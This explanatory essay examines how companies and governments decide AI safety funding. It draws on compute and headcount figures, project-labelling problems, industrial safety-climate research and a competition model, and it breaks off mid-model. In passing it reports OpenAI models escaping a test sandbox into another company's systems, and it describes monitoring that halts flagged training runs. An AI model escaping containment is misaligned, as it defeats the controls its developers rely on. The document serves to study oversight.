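# How company executives, boards and governments decide whether AI safety work is funded and kept going

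## Who decides on AI safety spending, and how much is spent

AI safety investment is the computing power, staff, money, time and decision-making authority that companies and governments devote to preventing harm from AI systems. The harms range from a chatbot reinforcing a user's delusions to a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developers' control. The work includes alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, as well as testing models for dangerous abilities, monitoring them in use and protecting them from theft.

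Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models, do much of the AI safety work themselves. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Governments also fund some of it, for example through CAISI, the US government's AI testing center (formerly the AI Safety Institute), and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). In each company or government, funding for this work depends on a small number of people: a chief executive and a few deputies, a board of directors, a president or minister, or the legislators who approve the budget. People disagree about how much the attitudes of these few matter, and the question is hard to settle, partly because outsiders know so little about what the companies spend.

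### What safety investment consists of

Most of the money goes to compute, the processing power that companies use to train, test and run AI models. Anthropic already spends tens of billions of dollars a year, mostly on chips and computing resources, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). Safety compute is the part used for safety research, testing and monitoring. It competes with capability research, which aims to make models more powerful, and with service to paying customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses this three-way split to model where extra safety compute should come from.

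Safety work also needs researchers and engineers, most of whom could be improving products instead. In November 2026 Anthropic began moving more than 100 technical employees, including some senior team leaders, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Mathur (2026) reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens, mainly from the teams that train and run its models.

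Companies also pause or delay training for safety work. In August 2026, OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks while it strengthened its research systems and attacked them to find weak points, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (2026). Anthropic announced on November 30 that it would start training its next frontier model in January instead of November. The delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if the company is not satisfied with its safety progress by then, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), an Associated Press story.

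Finally, safety teams need the authority to stop a run. OpenAI's monitoring system passes suspicious behavior to an automated investigator, which can page the safety, security and research teams. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and The Next Web reported that a run stops if staff cannot clear the flag in that time. Because the run stops by default, nobody has to persuade an executive to stop it. Such a rule is easy to write and may matter more than a large research grant.

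Spending alone is a poor measure of safety work, mainly because it doesn't show how much authority safety researchers have. A company with a hundred safety researchers who can only write memos would spend far more than one with ten who can block a launch, but it isn't obvious that its models would be safer. Safety budgets also leave out the cost of delaying a launch, which is mostly revenue that arrives late or goes to a rival. Anthropic cautions that compute is an imperfect measure too, because some safety research relies more on human expertise than on chips, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026). Outside the frontier companies, lack of knowledge is a more common obstacle than lack of money. In a survey presented in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 59% of organizations trying to put responsible-AI policies into practice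 named gaps in knowledge as an obstacle, and 48% named budgets.

### How a decision travels through a company

In an ordinary request, a research lead might ask for several hundred chips for a month to find out whether a new model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. Another team may want the same chips to train the model further. An executive who runs research, often a chief scientist, chooses between them, within totals that the chief executive has agreed. The board of directors rarely sees a request of this size, but it influences the choice indirectly by approving the broad plans and the largest contracts, and through its power to appoint and dismiss the chief executive.

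More senior people decide whether to hold back a model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages (research, internal use by employees, and public release) and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. An internal Safety Advisory Group "may" review the conclusions, and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board "may" oversee them, so it is unclear how often a dispute reaches directors. When the company paused training in August, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its president, Greg Brockman, announced the decision on social media alongside the company's blog post.

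Shortly before Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, members of its safety team warned the chief executive, Dario Amodei, that people might be able to use the model to create biological weapons. Amodei told the team to take the time it needed for testing, although competitors were rushing to release their own models and he was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. After almost a week, the team concluded that the model was less dangerous than it had feared, and the company launched it slightly late. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which retells reporting by Bloomberg, also reports that Amodei called the decision "painful".

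The decision reflected more than Amodei's character, because Anthropic already had a safety framework, a published set of rules on which model abilities trigger which safeguards. If the tests had shown that the model could significantly help people with basic technical knowledge make such weapons, the framework would have required stronger protections. If those were not ready, Anthropic would have had to deliberately weaken the model or postpone the launch. The safety team therefore had a recognized question to put to him and a recognized test for answering it. The delay was also short, so the episode gives little evidence of what Amodei would have done if the tests had shown that danger and the safeguards had needed six months.

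Anthropic's seven founders hold a special class of stock, and public shareholders have no voice in how the company is run, the Los Angeles Times reported. The company also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose directors and has no financial stake in the company. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them, and that the trust will take over only once enough founders have left. If he is right, the founders' attitudes matter a great deal for as long as they stay at Anthropic.

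### How a decision travels through a government

More people are involved in decisions about public money. In the United States, the president sends Congress a budget request, which may include money for AI testing. Congress then passes an appropriation, a grant of money to a public body for a set period, and can give more or less than the president requested, or nothing. The agency that receives the money divides it among its programs. For CAISI, the government's AI testing center, that agency is the Commerce Department. If Congress has set an amount for a program, the agency has little room to change it, but if Congress has granted a lump sum, officials can expand or shrink the testing center without a vote in Congress.

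Ministers hold more of the power over spending in Britain, so a committed minister there can do more alone than a committed US president can. The Treasury negotiates a budget with each department, usually covering several years, and Parliament approves the money and almost never changes the figures. The department that houses UK AISI decides how much the institute gets.

A company can change its safety spending faster than a government can. A chief executive with a loyal board can move a hundred engineers to safety work by announcing it, and can move them back just as fast. A government official who wants to start a program must first persuade several other people, but one who wants to cut off a program's funding may only have to leave it out of the next budget request.

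### What it means for safety work to be sustained

Support for safety work counts as "sustained" here if the resources survive a budget round, a change of leader and a costly conflict with a launch. A burst of spending after a scare is easy to produce and does not meet this standard. The budget round matters because safety teams bring in little identifiable revenue. The change of leader shows whether the organization supports the work or only one person did. The conflict with a launch is probably the hardest to survive, because safety work costs most then and the people who want to ship have their strongest case.

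Events at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 show why all of these have to be watched together. At the end of July the company reportedly disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether its models could cause catastrophes, and gave senior staff in separate teams responsibility for areas such as biology and cyberattacks. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (2026), citing the Financial Times, also reported that the company's head of safety and its ethics lead had recently left. That same month, OpenAI models under test had broken out of their sandbox, a sealed-off testing environment, and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI code. The training pause and the expanded monitoring followed in mid-August.

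Safety investment fell that summer if measured by the number of teams, but rose if measured by delays and compute. The reorganization is also ambiguous, because spreading specialists through a company can mean that every team now takes the risk seriously or that nobody in particular has to. One can tell which has happened by checking whether the company still runs the same tests, and gives them the same authority, once people are less alarmed.

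### What the public knows about the amounts

As of early December 2026, no leading company is known to publish a full safety budget covering money, staff and compute over a whole year. Developers have also become less open about their models in general. Their average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades how much they disclose, fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, with large gaps on compute, according to Stanford HAI. The few safety spending figures that exist are partial, and each is measured on a different base.

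The best of them is Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. It covers how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI systems, and how it allocates compute. Soni (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, that about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research in one sample week in July went to safety work. For research carried out by AI, the share was 12%. Anthropic called the figures conservative because it had classified work as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally.

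The 6% figure covers only one week. A large training run starting or finishing that week would have changed it considerably, and the staff transfers in November may have changed it since. It is also a share of research compute, not of Anthropic's whole computing budget, which includes the chips that serve customers. Still, the figure comes from inside the company and is based on a stated rule, and Anthropic has said that outside evaluators will monitor measures of this kind.

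OpenAI's nearest equivalent figure is for its new monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much compute as the activity it monitors. This is separate from the 20% of its compute that OpenAI promised to a safety team in 2023. The company did not say what share of its total compute is monitored. Monitoring would use about 2% of the total if that share were a tenth, and about 10% if it were half.

The only recent estimate of safety staff across several companies comes from Parmy Olson's Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (March 18, 2026). The companies declined to give Olson any figures, so she asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to make a count. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public pages for people doing safety-related work at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. It found 373 among more than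 11,000 employees, or a little over 3%. Mint's reprint of the column, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* (2026), puts 119 of them at Anthropic.

Glass.ai's count is inflated by outside bug hunters and fellows on temporary contracts, but it also misses people whose public profiles do not describe what they do. Such profiles are common at companies where many staff seem to have the title "member of technical staff". OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson that the estimates were too low, and all again declined to supply better ones. Anthropic said that 119 "materially understates" the number of people whose job is to reduce risks from advanced AI. That may well be true, but even if the real total were three times as large, it would still be about a tenth of the workforce. The estimate is good enough to show that full-time safety staff are a small minority,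 but much too rough to rank the companies.

Publications are easier to count but less informative. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (January 2026), Lennart Finke collected the titles of 59 posts on OpenAI's blog (2016 to 2025), 86 on Anthropic's (2021 to 2025) and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's index (from 2023). He had a Gemini model estimate from each title alone how likely the work was to concern safety, capabilities or something else. He then rounded the safety estimate to a yes or no and fitted a curve to each company's share of safety publications over time.

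The results show trends rather than a single percentage for each company. Anthropic's safety share fell steadily, OpenAI's rose, and DeepMind's rose slightly from a lower level. Finke had expected Anthropic to lead clearly. He concluded that someone judging OpenAI and Anthropic only by their recent output might rank them equal, and that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company dates mostly from around 2023. The margins of error overlap or nearly do, so even the order of the companies is uncertain.

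Readers who commented on a cross-posted version of Finke's count found larger problems. The count left out a separate alignment blog where many of Anthropic's safety posts exclusively appear, which could explain some of the decline. DeepMind publishes a lot of science unrelated to chatbots, which lowers its safety share. The most serious objection is that companies rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable, so the count misses most of the work that safety research is being compared with. A company could secretly double its capability research without changing its score. Finke agreed to add the missing blog in a second version. He was less convinced about the secrecy, since he would have expected successful results to appear after about six months. The commenter replied that frontier companies rarely share such research. Finke had already written that the count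 had only a dubious connection to what he wanted to know, and he recommended the Future of Life Institute's graded comparison of companies instead.

### Why the label on a project changes the total

Even with full access to a company's records, someone would have to decide which projects are safety projects. A small invented example shows how much the spending total depends on that decision.

Suppose a company uses 1,000 units of compute for research in a month and another 1,000 to serve customers. Sixty units of the research compute go to work that everybody would call safety, such as testing whether models deceive their overseers. Another forty go to training the company's chatbot to stop inventing facts. The company can honestly call that training either safety, because a false answer about a drug dose can hurt someone, or product quality, because customers pay more for a chatbot they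 can rely on.

| Label on the forty-unit project | Safety share of research compute | Safety share of all compute |
|---|---|---|
| Product quality | 6% | 3% |
| Half and half | 8% | 4% |
| Safety | 10% | 5% |

The company could report anything from 3% to 10% without changing how it uses its chips. Comparisons over time are just as unreliable. If the company cut the undisputed safety work from sixty units to forty-five the next year and began to label the chatbot project as safety, its reported share of research compute would rise from 6% to 8.5%, even though work on the problems that most worry safety researchers had shrunk by a quarter.

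The published figures already follow different rules. Under Anthropic's, a project that serves both purposes equally counts as capability work, though someone still has to judge what counts as equal. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a stricter rule that any compute with a positive effect on capabilities counts as capability compute, whatever it does for safety. The rule is meant to help outsiders verify pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities grow so that safety work can keep up. For that purpose, the dangerous mistake is counting a capability project as safety work. But the rule would leave out a good deal of real safety work, since a model that follows its users' intentions better is usually more useful as well. Glass.ai counted safety work more broadly, including people working to keep chatbots from sending users into psychosis.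 The invented chatbot project would probably count as safety in a headcount like Olson's and as capability under Dean and Larsen's rule.

Dean and Larsen concede that a precise definition is hard to give. They propose that companies log all their compute, sort it into categories, and publish the split, perhaps every two weeks, with an outside auditor checking it. Each report would describe about 30 randomly chosen projects that the company had classified as something other than capabilities work, so that readers could judge the labels. They also want the figures to appear in documents that carry a penalty for false reporting, such as financial disclosures. They think extra auditing measures could hold the error to about 6% even if a company tried to cheat. An error of that size would be tolerable for detecting a large slowdown, but the figures would be much less useful for telling whether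 a company's safety share had risen from 6% to 8%.

Until something like this exists, a change within one company under one fixed rule is better evidence than a comparison between companies. Delays and cancelled launches are harder to relabel as safety work than projects are, though a company that is simply behind schedule has a reason to call the delay a safety measure.

### Four views of what settles the amounts

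One view is that safety work gets what it needs when the people in charge believe in it. Amodei (2026) leans this way in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he writes that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of those who build it and the societies that govern it. A second view is that competition decides, because a leader who gives much more to safety than rivals do will fall behind them, whatever he or she believes. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports industry insiders saying something close to this. A third is that safety needs no separate budget because it is part of building a product that works. Anthropic's reply to Olson that safety is "not siloed into one function" partly reflects this view. A fourth is that only binding rules keep safety work funded, and the AI Futures Project tries to write such rules in the compute allocation requirements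 of *How to pace the US frontier* (2026). People can hold more than one of these views. Amodei, for example, begins his essay with the choices of builders and goes on to ask for legislation.

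## The case that leaders' commitment decides, and the evidence from older industries

A frontier AI company has no formula for how much safety work is enough, so someone has to decide, usually with incomplete evidence and a launch date approaching. On the first of the four views, the outcome depends mostly on what that person cares about. Chief executives control promotions as well as budgets, so a manager who delays a product over a safety concern learns within a year or two whether it helped or hurt his career, and so does everyone who worked with him.

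On this view, competitors, investors and rules constrain leaders but still leave them a lot of discretion. Amodei had a safety framework to guide him, but he still had to decide how patient to be over Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An executive in more of a hurry could probably have asked for an answer in two days without breaking any rule. An indifferent leader can also weaken safety work without cutting its budget, by leaving a senior post vacant or scheduling the review for the week before launch. Jan Leike, who resigned in 2024 as co-leader of an OpenAI safety team, complained about the company's priorities as well as its allocation of compute.

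The view can't be tested on frontier AI companies alone, because there are too few of them and their history is too short. Factories, refineries and hospitals have decades of injury records, and psychologists have spent much of that time studying whether managers' commitment to safety predicts injuries.

### How workers infer what managers want

The central idea in this research is safety climate, employees' shared view of how much safety counts when it conflicts with output. Dov Zohar, a psychologist at the Technion in Israel, published the first scale for measuring it in 1980. *A Multilevel Model of Safety Climate* (Zohar and Luria, 2005) explains how a decision at the top of a company changes what a machine operator does.

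Safety and speed may go together in the long run, but they often compete day to day. Workers face many rules, some of them contradictory, and can't tell from any single rule which goal comes first, so they look for a pattern in what managers do. If a supervisor tells them to skip certain precautions whenever production falls behind, they conclude that the company rewards speed, even if its posters promote safety. They act accordingly, because their praise, shifts and pay depend on what the company rewards. In an earlier study of army units, Zohar and Luria found that how often commanders chose safety when it conflicted with the mission predicted the unit's safety climate.

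The theory predicts that executives affect workers' behavior mainly through supervisors. Executives write policies and procedures, and supervisors turn these into instructions. Because procedures never cover every situation, supervisors have discretion, and two groups in one plant can end up with different climates. People also give too much weight to immediate consequences, and a supervisor's approval or annoyance comes the same day, while a raise or a transfer is months away and uncertain.

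To test this, Zohar and Luria surveyed 3,952 production workers in 401 work groups at 36 manufacturing plants. The workers answered one set of questions about top management and another about their direct supervisor. Over the next three months, observers made seven randomly timed visits to each group and recorded how often people worked safely. An inspector also audited the machinery and hazards at each plant.

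A correlation measures how closely two things vary together, from 0 (no relation) to 1 or −1 (a perfect one). The climate set by top management had a correlation of 0.46 with the plant's audit score, but only 0.20 with the behavior observers saw. The climate set by supervisors had a correlation of 0.38 with that behavior. As the theory predicted, top management's climate was linked to behavior entirely through the supervisors.

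With 36 plants, the margin of error around the 0.46 correlation is wide, from about 0.15 to 0.69, and the sample includes only plants whose managers agreed to take part. Commitment alone may also not explain the audit scores. They correlated at 0.42 with how routine and rule-bound the work was, measured with statements such as "There is only one way to do my work", which is nearly as high as their correlation with climate. The groups in rule-bound plants also differed less from one another. Committed managers may simply write more procedures (climate and rule-bound work correlated at 0.58), but the procedures themselves may account for part of the audit scores.

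In an AI company, the closest equivalent to a supervisor is the research lead who decides whether to spend another day investigating a strange test result. Even if the chief executive sincerely wants that work done, research leads may not do it if they are promoted mainly for raising benchmark scores.

### What the injury studies found

*Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) is a meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of 90 earlier studies. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) examines the narrower question of whether the safety climate or the injuries came first. The table gives the main results of both papers, corrected for imprecise measurement. A negative number means that a better safety climate or better leadership went with fewer injuries.

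| Relation | Correlation | Evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate shared by a group, and injuries | −0.39 | 13 samples, 421 groups | Christian and colleagues |
| One person's view of the climate, and injuries | −0.14 | 27 samples, 27,639 people | Christian and colleagues |
| Quality of leadership, and injuries | −0.16 | 7 samples, 1,585 people | Christian and colleagues |
| Group climate, and later injuries | −0.24 | 11 samples, 448 groups | Beus and colleagues |
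| Injuries, and later group climate | −0.29 | 10 samples, 251 groups | Beus and colleagues |
| Perceived management commitment, and later injuries | −0.30 | 10 samples, 431 groups | Beus and colleagues |

By the usual convention, correlations between 0.1 and 0.3 in size are weak and those between 0.3 and 0.5 are moderate. Take 100 work groups whose safety climate is better than the median. If climate had nothing to do with injuries, about 50 of them would also have fewer injuries than the median group. With a correlation of −0.39, about 63 would, and with −0.16, about 55. These figures are rough because they assume that both measures follow bell curves, which injury counts don't do closely. A correlation of −0.39 accounts for about 15% of the variation in injuries between groups, and −0.16 for less than 3%. Since accidents also depend on machinery, the type of work and luck, the stronger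 correlation would still be useful to an insurer, but it falls far short of showing that leaders decide the outcome.

The leadership figure also mostly reflects how employees rate the manager they deal with, on qualities such as being inspiring or having good relations with staff, so it doesn't measure a chief executive's attitude to safety. A remote executive's influence could be smaller than that manager's because it passes through many other people, or larger because it reaches everyone.

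Many of the data come from questionnaires, and someone who likes the boss may report both good leadership and few accidents. In the studies of individual perceptions, workers supplied 92% of the safety measures. But when Christian and colleagues separated the sources, group climate correlated more strongly with official and medical records (−0.42) than with accidents that workers reported themselves (−0.21), although the second figure comes from only two samples. So flattering answers probably do not explain the result. Official records have a different flaw, because workers who fear punishment don't report injuries, which can make an unsafe plant look safe. Beus and colleagues cite a US government audit suggesting that up to two-thirds of workplace injuries go unreported.

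Reverse causation is harder to dismiss. Only 12 of the 90 studies followed workplaces over time, and a year without accidents makes employees think well of management. Beus and colleagues found that past injuries predicted the present safety climate at least as well as the climate predicted later injuries. The exception was perceived management commitment, which predicted later injuries (−0.30) better than earlier injuries predicted it (−0.22). It was also the most reliable predictor of the climate components they examined. The −0.30 figure is probably the best single number for the view that leaders' commitment matters.

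Communication about safety was a much worse predictor of low injury rates. In four samples covering 96 groups, those that communicated more about safety later had slightly more injuries, though the samples were too small to rule out chance. Measuring managers' commitment before injuries occur also does not prove that commitment prevents them, since a plant with modern equipment may have both fewer accidents and managers who look committed.

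Other meta-analyses also find that the work environment matters, but they don't credit leaders alone. Nahrgang, Morgeson and Hofmann (2011), in *Safety at Work*, combined 203 samples totalling 186,440 people and found that a supportive environment, including support from coworkers as well as managers, explained the most variation in safety outcomes in every industry they examined. He and colleagues (2019), in *How Is Safety Climate Formed?*, reviewed 136 studies and found that interactions between people at work had the strongest link to safety climate, ahead of leadership.

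The kind of leadership seems to matter too. Clarke (2013), in *Safety leadership*, found that managers who actively monitor and correct work get more compliance with rules, while inspiring managers get more voluntary effort, such as helping colleagues work safely. Inspiring managers increased voluntary effort only by improving the safety climate. In a 2022 meta-analysis, Zhanna Lyubykh and colleagues at the University of Calgary's Haskayne School of Business found that clear direction about tasks contributed more to safety than visionary leadership. The school explained that the ambiguity of visionary leadership may get in the way of safe behavior (Haskayne School of Business, 2022). Lyubykh's team also found signs that journals in this field favor positive results, so the true correlations may be smaller than the published ones. If their main finding carries over to AI companies, a chief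 executive's essay about humanity's future would do less for safety than a plain instruction about who may stop a training run.

### Columbia: how a deadline reached the engineers

Accident inquiries can show how a decision made at the top reaches the people doing the work, which correlations cannot. Griffin and Curcuruto note in *Safety Climate in Organizations* that reviews of major accidents consistently point to how the organization was managed. Inquiries are also limited, though, because investigators study organizations that had a disaster and rarely those that made the same cuts without one.

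On January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. The shuttle broke up on its return on February 1, killing all seven astronauts. In its August 2003 report, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA's culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam did.

The board traced part of the problem to money. The shuttle program had lost about 40% of its purchasing power over the previous decade, and its workforce had shrunk from about 30,000 to 17,500. NASA's administrator, Sean O'Keefe, who had come from the White House budget office, was under pressure to show that the agency could control the costs of the International Space Station. NASA had committed to launching a key part of the station by February 19, 2004, and managers received a screensaver that counted down to that date.

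Foam had hit shuttles many times. In October 2002 a large piece came off the same part of the tank and struck one of the boosters. Program managers did not classify the strike as an anomaly they had to resolve, and cleared the next missions to fly. Each safe return made the foam look more like a maintenance problem.

Engineers saw the foam strike on Columbia when they reviewed film the day after launch, and they asked for pictures of the wing from military satellites or telescopes. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, called off a request to the Defense Department after she found no one with a formal requirement for the images. She was also due to help manage a coming flight, which a serious foam problem would have delayed. The engineers had to prove that the shuttle was in danger before they could get the pictures they needed to check. One of them, Rodney Rocha, drafted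 an email reminding his colleagues of the posters around NASA that read, "If it's not safe, say so." He never sent it to the mission's managers because he did not want to go over his superiors' heads.

Rocha's email closely fits Zohar's theory, because it shows an engineer inferring from managers' behavior a different priority from the one NASA displayed on its walls. This mattered because a study for the board found that a rescue by another shuttle would have been risky but possible if NASA had recognized the damage early.

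The case is less clear as evidence about leaders' attitudes. Nobody at the top decided to leave the wing unexamined, and O'Keefe may have cared a great deal about the crew, but his deadline still changed which questions were welcome several levels below him. Congress and the White House had also set much of the budget. The board recommended mostly structural remedies, including a technical authority with its own funding, because NASA's safety staff had depended for money on the program they were meant to check.

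### Texas City: a good injury record before an explosion

BP itself cut the budget at its Texas City refinery. On March 23, 2005, workers restarting a unit there overfilled a distillation tower. A faulty gauge showed the liquid level falling while it was rising, and a separate alarm failed. Hot fuel poured into an old vent system that released it into the open air, where it ignited. The explosion killed 15 contract workers in and around nearby trailers and injured about 180 people.

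In *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates industrial accidents, traced the causes of the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery up to the company's executives. BP's chief executive, John Browne, ordered a 25% cut in fixed costs across the refineries in 1999, after BP merged with Amoco, Texas City's former owner. Texas City reduced its training staff and removed a control-room post, so on the day of the explosion one operator was running three process units. He had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row. Amoco and then BP had also passed up several chances to replace the vent system with a flare, which would have burned the fuel off safely. In late 2004, executives challenged the refineries to cut another 25%.

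BP's declared goal throughout was "no accidents, no harm to people". The refinery manager had doubts and hired consultants to survey his workforce. In January 2005, two months before the explosion, they reported that they had never seen a site where the thought "I could die today" was so real. Workers told them the company rewarded production and keeping to budget before anything else. The survey was a far better warning than the official injury figures. The refinery's recordable injury rate in 2004 was the lowest in its history, although accidents killed three workers that year.

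A panel led by the former secretary of state James Baker found in 2007 that BP had mistaken falling rates of personal injury for evidence that it was controlling the risk of explosions. Slips and cuts are common, and managers can reduce them with gloves, handrails and reminders, but a corroded pipe or a bad gauge may hurt nobody for ten years and so not show up in injury rates.

The inquiries support the claim that executives' choices can outweigh their own safety statements, but they give less support to the hope that a new, committed leader will fix a company's safety problems. Tony Hayward took over from Browne in 2007 and promised to focus "like a laser" on safety. Three years later the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, which BP had leased, exploded and killed 11 people.

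### What happens when money is short

Workplace injury rates appear to depend partly on a company's finances, which is evidence against the view that leaders' commitment is nearly everything. Jonathan Cohn and Malcolm Wardlaw's *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (2016) used injury records from individual American workplaces. It found that injury rates rose with a company's debt and after its cash flow fell for reasons outside its control, and dropped when extra cash came in. Safety seems to be one of the things companies cut when they are short of money.

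Judson Caskey and Naim Bugra Ozel studied a subtler pressure in *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (2017). Investors punish companies that miss analysts' profit forecasts, so managers who are slightly short have a reason to speed up work or trim spending before the quarter ends. In companies that just met or narrowly beat forecasts, about one worker in 24 suffered an injury or illness in a year, roughly 12% more than the rate of about one in 27 in companies that missed or comfortably beat them. Companies in the first group also gave employees heavier workloads and made unusual cuts in discretionary spending.

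A defender of the first view can fairly answer that managers chose those cuts, and that one who cared more might accept a bad quarter rather than cut the training budget to meet a forecast. But that defender must also accept that the same leaders behave differently under different targets. The link was also stronger where unions were weaker and where injury claims had less effect on a company's insurance premiums, so outside pressure seems to change what managers are willing to give up. Neither study measured managers' attitudes, so they cannot show how much of the effect a committed leader would prevent.

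### Microsoft after a government rebuke

Microsoft resembles AI companies more closely than a refinery does, because its engineers also have to choose between new features and dull protective work. In 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of senior US officials, including the commerce secretary. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government officials and private experts, concluded in April 2024 that the break-in was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It blamed decisions that had lowered the priority of security, and it wanted Microsoft's chief executive and board of directors to address the culture themselves.

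Microsoft had begun a security program the previous November, and expanded it after the review. In May 2024 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told employees to "do security" when it conflicted with another priority. Microsoft tied a third of the individual-performance part of senior executives' annual cash bonuses to security, and added security to every employee's performance review. By September it said it had put the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers on the work. It had also removed 730,000 unused apps and 5.75 million inactive customer environments, any of which could have given an attacker a way in.

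This is good evidence that a chief executive who changes his mind can redirect a large company quickly. The pay rule may have mattered less than Nadella's attention. He asked for a smaller bonus that year because of the breach, which cut it roughly in half, to about $5 million. His total pay still rose to $79 million, nearly all of it in stock.

It is much harder to say whether customers became safer. In July 2025 attackers got around an incomplete fix for Microsoft's SharePoint server software and broke into hundreds of organizations, including the agency that looks after US nuclear weapons. There might have been more such breaches without the overhaul, but nobody can check.

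The timing weakens the idea that commitment starts at the top. Nadella had run Microsoft for ten years when the review came out, and the priorities it criticized had developed partly under him. He changed them most visibly after an outside body with access to the facts embarrassed the company in front of its largest customers. Microsoft had made a similar promise in 2002, when Bill Gates told employees to choose security over new features, and the review board cited his memo as a standard from which the company had drifted. The outside pressure was also short-lived, because the Trump administration dismissed the board's members in January 2025.

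### How far the comparison carries to AI

This evidence differs from AI most in the size of the accidents. Most of the injury research counts frequent, fairly minor harm, while the AI risks that worry people most are rare and enormous. Beus and colleagues found a correlation of −0.26 between safety climate and later injuries in studies that included minor ones. The correlation was −0.08 in studies that counted only injuries serious enough for official reporting, but there were just two of these, covering 50 groups, so the difference may be chance. The usual yearly totals can also hide a real link. *The Shelf Life of a Safety Climate Assessment* (Bergman, 2014) found that they make it look as if climate cannot predict severe incidents at all.

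So the injury studies don't settle whether a good safety climate prevents disasters. Texas City shows the danger of using small failures to judge the risk of large ones. An AI company could likewise reduce false answers and offensive replies every quarter without learning much about whether its next model might help someone build a biological weapon.

Leaders' attitudes are also harder to observe in AI companies. The psychologists asked workers what their managers did, whereas the public mostly knows AI executives through essays and interviews. According to Zohar's theory, employees discount such declarations. Some outside ratings of AI companies score "tone from the top", largely from published material. An anonymous staff survey, run by outsiders every few months, would be much closer to what the psychologists measured. It could ask what a team's lead did the last time a safety test threatened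 a deadline. Employees whose shares would lose value after a bad result might shade their answers, but the refinery workers were frank even though they also had jobs to lose.

Reverse causation takes a slightly different form in AI. A year without incidents can make executives look careful, just as it does plant managers, but a frightening year can also make them spend on safety, as OpenAI did after its models' sandbox escape. When a leader talks about safety while the safety budget grows, an observer can't tell whether the leader's convictions produced the increase or an incident produced both the talk and the increase.

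Leaders may matter more in AI than in a factory because most of the people a dangerous AI system could hurt do not work for its developer. Machine operators have a direct interest in avoiding injury, and they have unions and can claim compensation. People outside an AI company have no supervisor to complain to and cannot refuse an unsafe task, so they depend on the company's safety staff, whom managers can reassign, to speak for them.

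The other difference is that software agents now do some of the work. Anthropic says that Claude already leads about a quarter of its AI research and development. A software agent doesn't infer what the boss really wants from who gets promoted, at least not in the way that Zohar's machine operators did. Its priorities come from its training and instructions, so a careless order could spread through thousands of agents with no supervisor to soften it or object.

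## The case that competition decides, whatever leaders believe

On the second of the four views, competition affects safety spending more than a chief executive's concern for safety does. Suppose one company moves a fifth of its research compute from capability research to safety, and its rivals don't. Its next model comes out later or weaker, and it loses customers, investors and ambitious researchers. Eventually the board replaces the chief executive, or the company drops out of the small group that builds the most capable models. Either way, his convictions then make little difference to how safe those models are. Executives who are indifferent to safety never make such a shift, so the leaders who remain a few years later may talk differently about safety but spend much the same on it.

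*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes how competition could start to reduce safety spending. One company cuts its spending on safety, security and impact evaluation to develop faster. Its rivals then expect to fall behind, so they have a reason to make the same cut. The paper warns that companies could keep cutting until winning is barely worth it.

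The view that competition decides doesn't assume that leaders are greedy. Leaders who sincerely fear the technology may be more eager to stay ahead than indifferent ones, because falling behind would leave it to people they trust less. Evidence about a leader's character therefore can't refute the view. Refuting it would take examples of companies that face the same competition and still behave differently, for long enough that they lose something by it.

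### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned the argument into a small mathematical model, which they published in a journal in 2016. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses how many precautions to take. The model uses five quantities:

- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and μ.
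- μ is the importance of skill compared with risk-taking. When μ is small, the teams are about equally skilled, and skimping on precautions is the main way to get ahead.
- s is a team's safety level, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- e is the enmity between teams, from 0 (nobody minds who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

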